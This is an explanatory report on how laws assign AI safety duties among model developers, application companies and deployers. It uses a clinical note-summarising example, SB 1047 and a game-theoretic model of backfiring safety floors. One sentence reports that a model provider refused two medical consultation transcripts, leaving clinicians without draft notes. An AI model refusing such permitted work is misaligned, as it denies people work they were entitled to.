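# Who Should Carry Safety Duties for General-Purpose AI: Recent Proposals and the Incentives They Create

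## The companies between a trained model and its user

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks, such as writing text, answering questions or producing code, and that other companies can build products on. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known. A safety duty is a legal obligation to prevent, disclose, report or pay for harm from AI. Until recently there were few such duties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, found that companies still managed the risks of general-purpose AI largely by choice, and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to make their practices compulsory.

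A legislature can place safety duties on the model developer, the application company, the deployer, or any combination of them. The developer trains the general-purpose model. The application company adapts that model into a product for a particular use, and the deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or a bank, that uses the product in its own work. Choosing among them is difficult because each knows and controls different things, and because a duty on one can change what the others spend on safety.

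### From the model to the patient

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Benjamin Laufer, a researcher who studies how companies respond to AI rules, illustrates the problem with an example from medical software. A large developer trains a general-purpose model, and a medical software company adapts it to summarise physicians' notes. If a hospital's doctors then rely on those summaries when they treat people, three organisations stand between the training data and a patient who chose none of them.

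Chains like this already operate. Elation Health, an American company, sells records software for primary care, and its 46,000 clinical users look after 24 million patients. According to Anthropic's *Elation Health delivers faster clinical insights with Claude*, one feature uses Claude to summarize a patient's recent visits, laboratory trends and treatment changes, with citations to the chart. Elation launched the feature in September 2025 on another developer's model. It then tested Claude on primary-care tasks, connected it in three days and moved all its users across in roughly two weeks. This is Anthropic's own marketing, so its praise for Claude is weak evidence, but the sequence of events is more useful. The application company chose the developer and later replaced it, and clinicians got a different model inside a feature they already used.

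Real supply chains are more complex than three organisations in a row. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 large model providers and used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. The resulting network includes about 9,700 organisations, such as chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers and investors. This count is rough. Excluding organisations that appear only once or twice reduces it to 4,520, and the network omits private deals.

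A company is upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs for its AI work, and the company it supplies is downstream. Many companies are both. OpenAI runs a research lab, supplies models to other companies and operates its own chatbot. *Clinicians can 'chat' with medical records through new AI software, ChatEHR* (Stanford Medicine, 2025) describes a tool that Stanford built for its own clinicians to summarise charts and answer questions about them, which makes Stanford both application company and deployer. The names are best read as roles, and writers use them differently. In EU law the model developer is a "provider", while *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) uses "deployer" for the company that adapts the model and "user" for an organisation such as a hospital.

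### Fine-tuning, access and thresholds

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data to suit it to a task. The work is often shared. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes the developer supplying the model and the computers, and the downstream company supplying specialist data and expertise. A downstream company, such as the medical software company, can fine-tune the model without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer doesn't need to know what the fine-tuning is for.

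A developer can keep the model on its own servers and let customers use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model and receive its answers. The developer can then monitor use, change the model or cut off access. Laufer recounts that in June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew both models from everyone. A medical software company that had built on either model would have needed a replacement immediately.

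A developer can instead release a model with open weights, publishing the learned numbers that determine its behaviour so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Nobody can recall the model afterwards. Users can trivially disable safeguards outside the model, such as content filters, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), and advanced open models trail the best closed ones by only several months.

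Open-weight models appeal to medical software companies because patients' words can stay on the companies' own machines. *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (2026) compared notes on 250 medical consultations written by GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model used through an API, and by a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3, a small open-weight Google model run on a local device. An automated checker accepted 98.4% of GPT-4.1's notes within three rounds of correction and 83.2% of Gemma's within five.

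Lawmakers also need a way to decide which models a rule covers. One option is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which the rule applies. Regulators can check this amount easily and before any harm has occurred. But Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the measure is crude, because a bot that spreads misinformation may need little computation and a harmless climate model may need a great deal.

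### What each company can see and change

Every product built on a model inherits its developer's decisions, which Laufer lists as training, general evaluation, safeguards and documentation. For some risks, the developer is best placed to act. A model may reproduce sensitive material from its training data, for example, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that a fix in the model is more reliable than overlapping safeguards from every company that builds on it. The developer's decisions can also affect people who use other companies' products. In the test on 250 consultations, GPT-4.1's provider refused two of the transcripts. In a working hospital, this would have left two doctors without a draft note, regardless of what the software company had promised them.

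The developer knows little about the hospital itself. Wang and colleagues argue that general testing does not close this gap, because the harm depends on the combination of a model with particular users, institutions and tasks, and a test of the model alone leaves those out. Privacy rules can widen the gap. Anthropic reports that Carta Healthcare, a health software company, uses Claude through Amazon's cloud service with an assurance that nobody will train models on its customers' data. This protects patients, but it also removes one way that errors in real notes could lead to a better model.

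The medical software company is closer to the work. It chooses the clinical tests, decides whether and how to fine-tune, and monitors errors after launch. An overall accuracy score is not enough, because a summary can be fluent and mostly right but still change the clinical meaning. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) therefore calls for validation on the particular task and workflow, with explicit checks for omissions. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* gives an example from Healthwatch England, a patients' organisation. A scan had shown "null demyelination", meaning that a form of nerve damage was absent, but the AI tool recorded it as present.

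Once the product is in use, the software company depends on its customers to find such errors. Abridge, which makes note-taking software for hospitals, tracks clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments, according to HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026). This kind of monitoring catches only the errors that clinicians notice. The software company also has trouble finding flaws that came with the base model, and has to rely on the model developer's assurances about them.

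Commercial products that write notes of medical consultations often leave errors in them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations through three such products and obtained 565 notes, of which 31.3% contained at least one error that still stood after a deliberately hostile check by AI reviewers. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The percentage depends heavily on the reviewers' standard, and ranged from 28% to 97% on a sample of the notes. The products also had no access to patient records, which many hospitals would connect. Excluding the two kinds of error that a record would have prevented lowers the rate to 24.8%. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes similar faults in 20 products that the province had approved for doctors. In tests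 that used only two simulated recordings, twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed and nine fabricated content.

Readers cannot tell from results like these whether a wrong drug name came from the developer's model, the software company's adaptation, or the interaction between the two. Fox and colleagues could not obtain even a version number for any of the three products.

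The hospital sees the patient and the finished summary, and it controls human review, in which a doctor compares the two. Laufer puts human review on the software company's list, which is partly right because the company designs the screen on which the doctor approves the text. But the hospital decides whether doctors have to read the text and how much time they get. In Ontario, guidelines told doctors to review the notes by hand, but nothing required them to confirm in the software that they had done so, and the Auditor General recommended that vendors build in such a step. A hospital can also run its own tests. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) describes how clinical staff at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital in London assess AI summaries in live use.

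The American Medical Association argues that physicians should not have to be the last check against patient harm from clinical AI when much of its development is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). Its framework for AI that performs clinical functions would assign accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*). This principle is sensible but hard to apply here, because the company that knows about a risk often cannot act on it. Reed and colleagues conclude that no single organisation has a complete picture of the system, partly because companies keep what they know confidential and partly because some risks appear only when the components are combined.

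### Kinds of safety duty

A safety floor is a rule that sets the lowest level of safety a company may supply, and it applies before a product reaches anyone. The Auditor General of Ontario cites the example of National Health Service England, which since April 2025 has directed hospitals and doctors to use only AI note-taking systems registered as medical devices with the medicines regulator. Ontario's own purchasing process had no comparable floor for accuracy. Bidders needed 371 points out of 530, and accuracy was worth 20, so a product that scored zero on accuracy could still win approval.

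A disclosure duty requires a company to tell regulators, customers or the public how it tested a product and what the product's limits are, but does not require it to improve anything. In the medical chain, this duty can help the developer's knowledge reach the software company and then the hospital, which otherwise learn only what their suppliers choose to tell them.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that the Act requires developers of the most capable models to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". But a developer can report only the incidents it learns of, and in the medical example the first person to notice a false diagnosis will usually be a doctor or the patient, two companies removed from the developer.

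Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, and the prospect of paying may make the company more careful from the start. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to the makers of defective components and software. Wang and colleagues warn, however, that a remedy after the event may be inadequate for catastrophic or irreversible harm, which is their main reason for accepting some rules that apply before release.

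### How the other companies respond

Companies left out of any safety duty will adjust to it. Laufer compares this to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on large suppliers. Restaurants would check more, and suppliers, counting on those checks, might relax their own quality controls. In the medical chain, the developer is the supplier, and it might put less into general testing and safeguards once the software company has to meet a standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this reaction with a mathematical model of one developer and one application company.

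For any proposal, Laufer would ask which company it holds to a standard and how the other companies will respond.

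## Reading a bill to see whom it makes responsible

Titles and news reports rarely show which company a bill makes responsible, so readers need to check the text. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. The press calls all of them AI legislation. Reporters have described both Colorado's AI Act and California's SB 53 as landmark laws, although Colorado's is about discrimination by automated decision systems and California's is about catastrophic risks from the most capable models.

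### Where a duty can fall

Curl and Rozenshtein, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, identify seven points where a legislature could intervene. They sort these points by role, since one company can have several roles.

| Point of intervention | Example of a rule | A main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and manufacturers | Export controls on advanced chips | Cannot separate harmful uses from beneficial ones |
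| Cloud computing companies | Checks on customers' identities | Developers may move to foreign suppliers |
| Data suppliers | Consent before collecting biometric data | Suppliers can work from other jurisdictions |
| Model developers | Published safety tests, outside audits | Many harms depend on uses the developer does not control |
| Application companies | Reports of product failures | Products that cross industries face gaps or conflicting rules |
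| Platforms such as marketplaces and social networks | Identity checks on buyers of dangerous chemicals | Platforms often cannot tell that AI is involved |
| End users, including hospitals | Human review of important decisions | Reviewers may approve whatever the AI produces |

Rules near the top of the table are less targeted. A limit on chips slows medical research as much as weapons work, but regulators have few companies to watch, since Nvidia alone has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design. Rules near the bottom can target a particular use, but only if someone can monitor a very large number of uses.

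Lawyers often start by looking for the "least-cost avoider", the party that could have prevented a harm most cheaply, but this doesn't settle much for general-purpose AI. If a patient relies on false medical advice from an AI product, the developer could have trained a more cautious model, the application company could have added warnings, a platform could have labelled the content and the patient could have checked it. Curl and Rozenshtein expect reasonable people to disagree about which of these was cheapest. It is easier to determine whom a bill's text binds, and that has to be done first.

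### An order for reading

1. Find the defined actors. Duties attach to terms such as "developer" or "provider", and the definition can be much wider or narrower than the everyday word.
2. Find the trigger that brings a company within the definition. This can be training compute, training cost, yearly revenue or the type of use, and some texts combine two of these.
3. List what each actor must do, and when. A duty to publish a safety plan demands much less than a duty to withhold an unsafe model.
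4. Look for exemptions, including any inside the definitions.
5. Find who enforces the rules and what the penalty is. Curl and Rozenshtein would also ask whether anyone outside the company can observe compliance and whether the agency has the money and expertise to act. A high chance of getting caught deters more than a large fine.
6. Check what the text stops others from imposing. The others may be states, courts or companies writing contracts.

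People often skip the sixth step, but a clause that imposes no new duty can still change who is responsible. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that AI developers already have a duty to take reasonable care under tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. A new law can add to that duty or remove it.

An immunity clause protects a company from lawsuits it would otherwise face. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, for example, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. A person defamed by a post can still sue whoever wrote it, so the law leaves responsibility with the user. California took the opposite approach to AI with AB 316, which stops defendants from avoiding responsibility by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

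Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, can have a similar effect. Suppose that a state requires model developers to test how well their models summarise medical notes, and Congress then bars states from regulating model development without requiring any tests itself. Developers lose that duty, and Congress does not explicitly assign it to another company. But the medical software company and the hospital must still take reasonable care, so they have to check more or bear more of the risk, some of which passes to patients. Federal bills now contain preemption clauses. Patients could still sue under a clause that overrides only state AI statutes, but a clause that also overrides tort law could prevent them from suing.

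### SB 1047, step by step

SB 1047 is a useful bill to practise on because it used nearly all of these devices. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the California legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so its duties never took effect.

*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) described two responsible groups: developers of large models and companies that provide the computing power to train them. The bill itself, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), also defined a company as a developer if it spent heavily to fine-tune somebody else's model. It gave duties to independent auditors too, and the state could fine those who broke the audit rules deliberately or recklessly.

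The bill treated a company as a developer if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A company had to meet both the operation and cost thresholds, so a training run of more than 10^26 operations that cost $60 million fell outside the bill. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the operation thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation. The bill also covered operators of computing clusters that could perform at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in just under twelve days.

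*Duties.* Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, write and follow a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy of that protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Such harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or something comparably grave. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not release the model. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. A cluster operator had lighter duties. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was, assess whether the customer intended to train one,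 and be able to cut the customer off.

The bill exempted developers from any requirement that strictly conflicted with a federal contract. Its definition of "person", and therefore of "developer", excluded government bodies. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count as critical harm.

The attorney general could sue to enforce the bill. If a developer's violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. The penalty for a cluster operator's first violation was at most $50,000. Even if nobody had been harmed, the attorney general could ask a court to order compliance.

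The bill voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's product, so a developer couldn't use its terms of service to make an application company pay. The bill left duties under other laws in place and did not apply where federal law preempted it.

In the medical example, almost all of these duties would have fallen on the model developer. The software company would have had duties only if its fine-tuning passed the very high thresholds, and the hospital would have had none. An AI summary with the wrong drug name would not have counted as a critical harm, so the patient would have had to rely on other laws.

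Read literally, the text also has a gap. Its list of modified copies for which the original developer remained answerable includes copies fine-tuned with less than the threshold amount of computing, but only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The developer still had to consider cheaper fine-tuning in its tests, but a court might have doubted whether the developer's duty of care extended to the resulting model, unless somebody had also combined the model with other software.

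### Models or uses

The main dispute over SB 1047 was whether the law should regulate models or what people do with them. In Time's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argued for regulating uses. An electric motor can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, he wrote, and it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. He said the motor's manufacturer cannot guarantee that nobody will build a bomb with it, and that an AI developer is in the same position.

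Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, argued that federal law already punishes people who make biological weapons or launch large cyberattacks. It also objected that American technology rules normally begin to apply when a product reaches consumers. Both arguments assume that the person who decides how to use a technology is the one who can prevent the harm.

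This assumption is right for many products, but Ng's argument is weaker against the bill. SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care, not to provide a guarantee, and it banned release only where the risk was unreasonable. Andreessen Horowitz also warned, about an earlier draft, that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. That would be a misreading of the final text. The bill's definitions covered modified copies of models, but its main duties fell on developers, and a small startup that adapted a model did not count as one.

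Newsom, for different reasons, objected to the bill's use of cost and computing to decide which models it covered. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that California might need to act alone, but he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, so the rule could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He assumed that risk depends on what a system can do and where people use it, and that size is a poor guide to both.

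In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the veto message faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The two criticisms are compatible, because a size threshold can be both too broad and too narrow, as Wang and colleagues pointed out. The bill's text supports Newsom's worry about small models, because the agency could lower the operation counts but not remove the $100 million floor. His point about basic functions is less convincing. Mark Lemley, a law professor, made a similar point in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, calling the safeguards overkill for an AI designed to write poetry. But the duties concerned only critical harms, and a company that used a covered model to write poems had none of those duties, while the general-purpose model itself may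 also be able to help with a cyberattack.

Supporters assumed that a developer can find a dangerous ability before release and keep it from the public. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) noted that the large laboratories had already promised the White House that they would test their models. He defended the threshold of 10^26 operations as a clear way to exclude models that, on the evidence then available, could not cause critical harm. Curl and Rozenshtein, who take no side, add that courts may never reach a foreign or anonymous attacker, which is a reason to act early against some harms. They also warn that few abilities are dangerous in every context. Detailed knowledge of viruses, for example, could help someone make a weapon or a vaccine, so restricting it may prevent both.

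Representative Zoe Lofgren challenged the supporters' assumption in a letter from the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), writing that no standardised tests yet existed that could confirm with confidence whether a system could cause a critical harm. Gandhi replied in *Setting the Record Straight*, on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, that society should not wait for perfect information and that leading laboratories had agreed to run such tests anyway. This only partly answers Lofgren, because the laboratories' promises show that they thought testing worthwhile but not that a test would find the danger. But even if tests are unreliable, waiting for a harmful use to appear is not obviously safer.

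Lofgren also predicted that if the law held developers liable for misuse by others, they would stop publishing open-weight models, and the smaller companies that built on those models would lose them. Wiener had already written in July that the shutdown duty applied only to models still in the developer's control. That answers Lofgren's separate objection to "kill switches", but it does not remove the risk of liability after publication. How much risk the bill added is unclear. Wiener, like Kohler and Klaus, pointed out that injured people could already sue. Andreessen Horowitz replied that contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims for purely financial losses. That limit would matter little to victims of a weapon, who would have signed no contract.

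A legislature can regulate both AI models and their uses. Gandhi wanted separate laws for deepfakes and other present harms, and Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the month before the veto. In 2025 the legislature returned to regulating developers and passed SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

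## A two-company model of how firms respond to a safety rule

A bill's text shows which companies it binds but not how the companies it leaves out will react, and few AI safety rules have been in force long enough to provide much evidence. Laufer and colleagues instead use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. They posted the paper as a preprint in March 2025, rewrote it that June and published it in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences on July 20, 2026.

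The preprint begins with a simple game that needs only school algebra, in which the companies choose only how much safety to supply. The journal version drops that game and keeps a harder one, in which the companies also choose how well the product performs. It is also more guarded, describing its theorems as "existence results", which prove that an outcome can occur for some costs and revenues, and adding that the range of rules that do harm can be narrow. Both main conclusions already appear in the simple game.

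### The order of moves

There are two companies in the simple game, a model developer and an application company. In the preprint, Laufer and colleagues have the players act in this order:

1. The regulator announces a safety floor for the developer, for the application company, or for both. A floor of zero means no rule.
2. The two companies agree on a revenue share, the fraction of the product's revenue that goes to the developer.
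3. The developer builds the general-purpose model and brings it to some level of safety, or withdraws.
4. The application company adds to that level, or withdraws. It cannot take the product below the level the developer supplied.
5. The product earns revenue and the companies split it as agreed. If either has withdrawn, both get nothing.

An upstream floor applies to the model as the developer hands it over. A downstream floor applies to the finished product, so the developer's work counts towards it. For example, if the downstream floor is 0.40 and the developer has supplied 0.25, the application company needs to add only 0.15. If the developer has supplied nothing, the application company must add the full 0.40.

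In this model, a company must either meet the safety floor or leave the market, and the regulator always knows which it has done. Real regulators have to find out whether companies comply, and a medical software company might pass a test without making its summaries much safer.

The game also treats safety as a single number covering anything that lowers the probability or severity of harm, and a unit of safety from the developer is worth exactly as much as a unit from the application company. This is a strong assumption, because the medical software company may be unable to find a flaw in the base model, and then no amount of its own spending would make up for the developer's neglect. In that case, a developer's cutback could do more damage than the game predicts. The game also assumes that the application company can't make the product less safe, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge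 in a note to the June 2025 version that fine-tuning can erode a model's safety, especially when its weights are open.

### Payoffs and best responses

Let x be the safety the developer supplies and y the safety of the finished product. Let s be the developer's share of revenue and r the revenue that each unit of safety brings in. The costs of safety work are c for the developer and k for the application company. The two payoffs are:

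developer's profit = s·r·y − c·x²

application company's profit = (1 − s)·r·y − k·(y − x)²

Each company pays only for the safety it adds, and its cost rises with the square of the amount. Revenue rises linearly with the safety of the finished product, so the game assumes that customers pay for safety. A hospital may well pay more for accurate summaries, but the game fits less well for the catastrophic harms that SB 1047 addressed, which would fall mostly on people who had not bought the product.

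The way to solve a game like this is to start from the last move. The application company sees x and decides how much to add. One more unit brings it (1 − s)·r, and the cost of one more unit grows as it adds more. The two are equal when it has added (1 − s)·r/(2k), so it stops there unless a downstream floor f forces it to go further:

y = the larger of f and x + (1 − s)·r/(2k)

The application company will meet the floor only if it doesn't lose money by doing so. That requires the developer to have supplied at least

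x = f − √((1 − s)·r·f/k)

and if x is lower than this, the application company withdraws.

The developer can work all of this out in advance, so it considers two options. It can supply s·r/(2c), the amount it would choose with no rule, or the smallest amount that meets the upstream floor and keeps the application company in business. It chooses the more profitable option that the rules allow, or withdraws if both lose money.

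### One case in numbers

The simplest case sets r, c and k to 1 and splits revenue evenly. The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between rows are meaningful. Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East that the model "is not a measure of any existing law", and no row represents one.

| Rule | Developer supplies | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Application company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
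| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream floor of 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Downstream floor of 1 | 0.293 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Upstream floor of 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| Upstream floor of 0.5 and downstream floor of 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With no rule, the developer supplies 0.25 and the application company adds 0.25. Each receives half of the 0.50 total and pays 0.25², or 0.0625, which leaves 0.1875.

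A downstream floor of 0.40 makes the finished product less safe, because the companies reach 0.50 without a rule. If the developer now supplies nothing, the application company still has to bring the product to 0.40. The developer then collects half of 0.40, which is 0.20, and pays nothing, so it does better than the 0.1875 it earned before. The application company collects 0.20 and pays 0.16. It loses most of its profit, but the remaining 0.04 is better than withdrawing, so it stays.

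*A downstream floor of 1.* Under this floor, the developer has to do some of the safety work. If the application company did all of it, it would collect 0.5 and pay 1, so it would withdraw and the developer would earn nothing. The developer therefore supplies 0.293 of the required safety, just enough to bring its partner's profit up to zero, and keeps 0.414 in profit. Safety doubles, and the application company loses all the profit it used to earn. In practice, a software company facing zero profit would probably leave for another line of business, but the model assumes it stays. If the floor rises above 2, both companies give up and there is no product.

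*An upstream floor of 0.40.* The developer must supply 0.40. The application company adds its usual 0.25 whatever the developer does, because its costs and revenue share haven't changed. An upstream floor used alone therefore never lowers safety in this game. If the floor were above about 0.68, the developer would lose money and withdraw, so the safest product this kind of rule can produce scores about 0.93.

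With safety floors on both companies, the developer supplies 0.5 and the application company adds 0.5. Each collects 0.5 and pays 0.25. Both earn more than they did with no rule, and the product is twice as safe.

The profit columns also help to predict which bill each company will support. In the table, the developer earns the most under a strict rule on the application company, and the application company earns the most under a rule on the developer. A developer that endorses strict standards for medical software may sincerely want safer hospitals, but in this game its motive would be profit.

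### When a downstream floor backfires

A safety floor backfires when it leaves the final product less safe than it would be with no rule. In the case above, only downstream floors between 0.375 and 0.5 backfire. A developer that supplies no safety earns half the floor, which exceeds the 0.1875 it earns by carrying on as before only if the floor is above 0.375. With a floor of 0.30, supplying nothing would earn it 0.15, so it carries on as before and safety stays at 0.50. A floor of 0.5 or more guarantees at least as much safety as the market would have supplied. The worst floors are those just over 0.375, which reduce the product's safety by about a quarter.

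Laufer and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.1 that the simple game has such a range of floors for any costs and revenues, as long as both companies get some of the revenue. The proof has three steps.

First, safety can fall only if the application company meets the floor exactly. Any outcome in which it exceeds the floor was also available without the rule, and the developer rejected it then.

Once the application company is going to meet the safety floor exactly, the developer receives s·r·f however much safety it contributes. Adding safety then only raises the developer's costs, so it cuts its contribution until any further cut would make the application company leave.

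Finally, if the floor is below the level the market would have reached but close enough to it, the developer loses only a tiny amount of revenue by letting the product slip to the floor and saves much more on safety work.

The theorem promises that a harmful range exists and leaves open how wide it is. When the developer can cut its own contribution to nothing, the range is s·r/(4c) wide, which gives 0.125 in the case above. It grows with the developer's share, because a developer with a larger share does more of the safety work when there is no rule and so has more to cut. Working through the formulas for other shares, with the remaining figures still equal to 1, gives these ranges:

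| Developer's share of revenue | Downstream floors that backfire |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.44 to 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.375 to 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.31 to 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.29 to 0.50 |

The market would reach 0.50 at each of these shares, so the floor that looks weakest to a regulator is the most damaging when the developer takes 90%. The range widens more slowly at the top of the scale because an application company that receives a tenth of the revenue cannot afford to do everything alone, and the developer has to supply something to keep it going.

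Adding an upstream floor doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the regulator sets floors of 0.10 upstream and 0.40 downstream. The developer supplies 0.10 and earns 0.20 minus 0.01, or 0.19, which is still slightly more than it would earn with no rule. The product ends up at 0.40. An upstream floor of 0.20 shrinks the harmful range of downstream floors to between 0.455 and 0.50, and an upstream floor of 0.25 eliminates it. The developer would have supplied 0.25 with no rule, so a regulator could prevent backfiring in this case by forbidding the developer to cut back. To do that, the regulator would have to know how much the developer would have supplied.

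### Why both companies may prefer floors

With no rule, each company earns 0.1875, although each could earn 0.25 if both invested more. Suppose they promise beforehand to supply 0.5 each, and the developer keeps its promise. The application company would earn 0.25 by keeping its own promise but 0.3125 by supplying only 0.25, so it supplies 0.25. The developer then earns 0.125, less than it would have earned without the promises. A sensible developer expects this and supplies 0.25 from the start.

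This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both companies would benefit from an agreement, but each does better by breaking it. Floors on both companies prevent either from doing so, which is why Laufer and colleagues describe regulation as a commitment device. The floor of 1 stops the application company from adding only 0.25, and the floor of 0.5 stops the developer from returning to 0.293.

Theorem 3.2 shows that a safety rule can raise both companies' profits whenever each gets some share of the revenue. The rule makes the developer supply slightly more safety than it would with no rule. It also sets the floor on the finished product above the no-rule level by twice that increase, so the application company has to add the same extra amount. In the case above, floors of 0.30 for the developer and 0.60 for the finished product raise each company's profit from 0.1875 to 0.21.

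This is because each company had already stopped at the point where a little more safety would cost as much as it brought in, so it loses almost nothing when pushed slightly past that point. But it also receives its share of the revenue from the other company's extra work, at no cost to itself.

The gain is largest with floors of 0.5 upstream and 1 downstream, the last row of the table, and disappears at 0.75 and 1.5. Floors stricter than that still make the product safer, but the companies would rather have no rule. The game can't be used to decide which floors a government should choose, because it includes no payoff for patients and bystanders. The theorem finds floors that suit the companies, and a regulator who cares about people harmed by the product might reasonably want stricter ones.

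The theorem also compares floors only with having no rule. The developer in the example earns 0.25 under joint floors and 0.414 under a downstream floor alone, so it has good reason to support regulation in general and then argue that the duty belongs downstream.

The preprint suggests that its result may help explain why AI companies sometimes ask for regulation. That is possible, but a large company that wanted to burden smaller rivals would also ask for it. The journal version has a more interesting reading, in which a flat percentage of revenue is a crude contract and the floors work like a better one that requires each company to do a stated amount of safety work. If companies could write and enforce such contracts themselves, they would have less need for a law to make them keep their promises.

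### Whether bargaining solves the problem

So far the revenue share has stayed at one half. In reality, a company that expected to bear the cost of a rule might ask for a larger share, which might stop a weak floor from backfiring. Laufer and colleagues tested this by letting the companies settle the share after they learn of the floor. In their example, every cost and revenue figure is again 1 and the downstream floor is 0.49.

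If the companies choose the share that maximises their combined profit, the developer's share rises to almost 88%. The developer and the application company each supply 0.245, bringing the product to 0.49 instead of 0.50. The developer earns 0.37, while the application company's earnings fall from 0.1875 to nothing, so it is hard to see why the application company would sign such a deal.

Other ways of bargaining give it a better result. The companies might choose the share that makes the smaller of the two profits as large as possible (the "egalitarian" solution), or the share that maximises the two profits multiplied together (the solution named after the mathematician John Nash). In this case, both solutions give the developer about 25% of the revenue. The developer supplies nothing, and each company earns about 0.125, a third less than with no rule. The product is also 2% less safe than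 with no rule. The drop is small because the floor is so close to the market level, but renegotiating the share did not prevent it.

### Adding performance

Developers also spend money on making models more capable, and safety work can help or hinder that. The game in the journal version therefore has two choices for each company, performance P and safety S. Customers pay a price for each, p for performance and q for safety, so revenue is p·P + q·S. The cost of supplying them is

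cost = a·P² + 2h·P·S + b·S²

where a and b are the costs of performance and safety taken separately, and h shows how they interact. When h is negative, doing both together is cheaper than doing each alone. When h is zero they don't affect each other, and when it is positive each makes the other more expensive. The developer pays this cost on what it supplies, and the application company pays on what it adds.

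Laufer and colleagues prove versions of both theorems for this game, with conditions on h. Some floors backfire whenever, for each company, h is below the smallest of √(a·b), a·q/p and b·p/q. This is the same condition under which companies with no rule would invest in both performance and safety. If they would invest in performance alone, safety starts at zero and no floor can lower it.

The condition gets harder to satisfy as customers care less about safety. When a and b are both 1 and customers pay equally for safety and performance, the condition holds for any h below 1. If they pay half as much for safety, the limit falls to 0.5. The range of harmful floors also shrinks. When h is zero and the developer gets half the revenue, halving the price of safety moves the range from 0.375–0.50 to 0.19–0.25. So backfiring is mainly a danger in markets that already reward safety, perhaps hospital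 software, and less so where customers hardly notice it.

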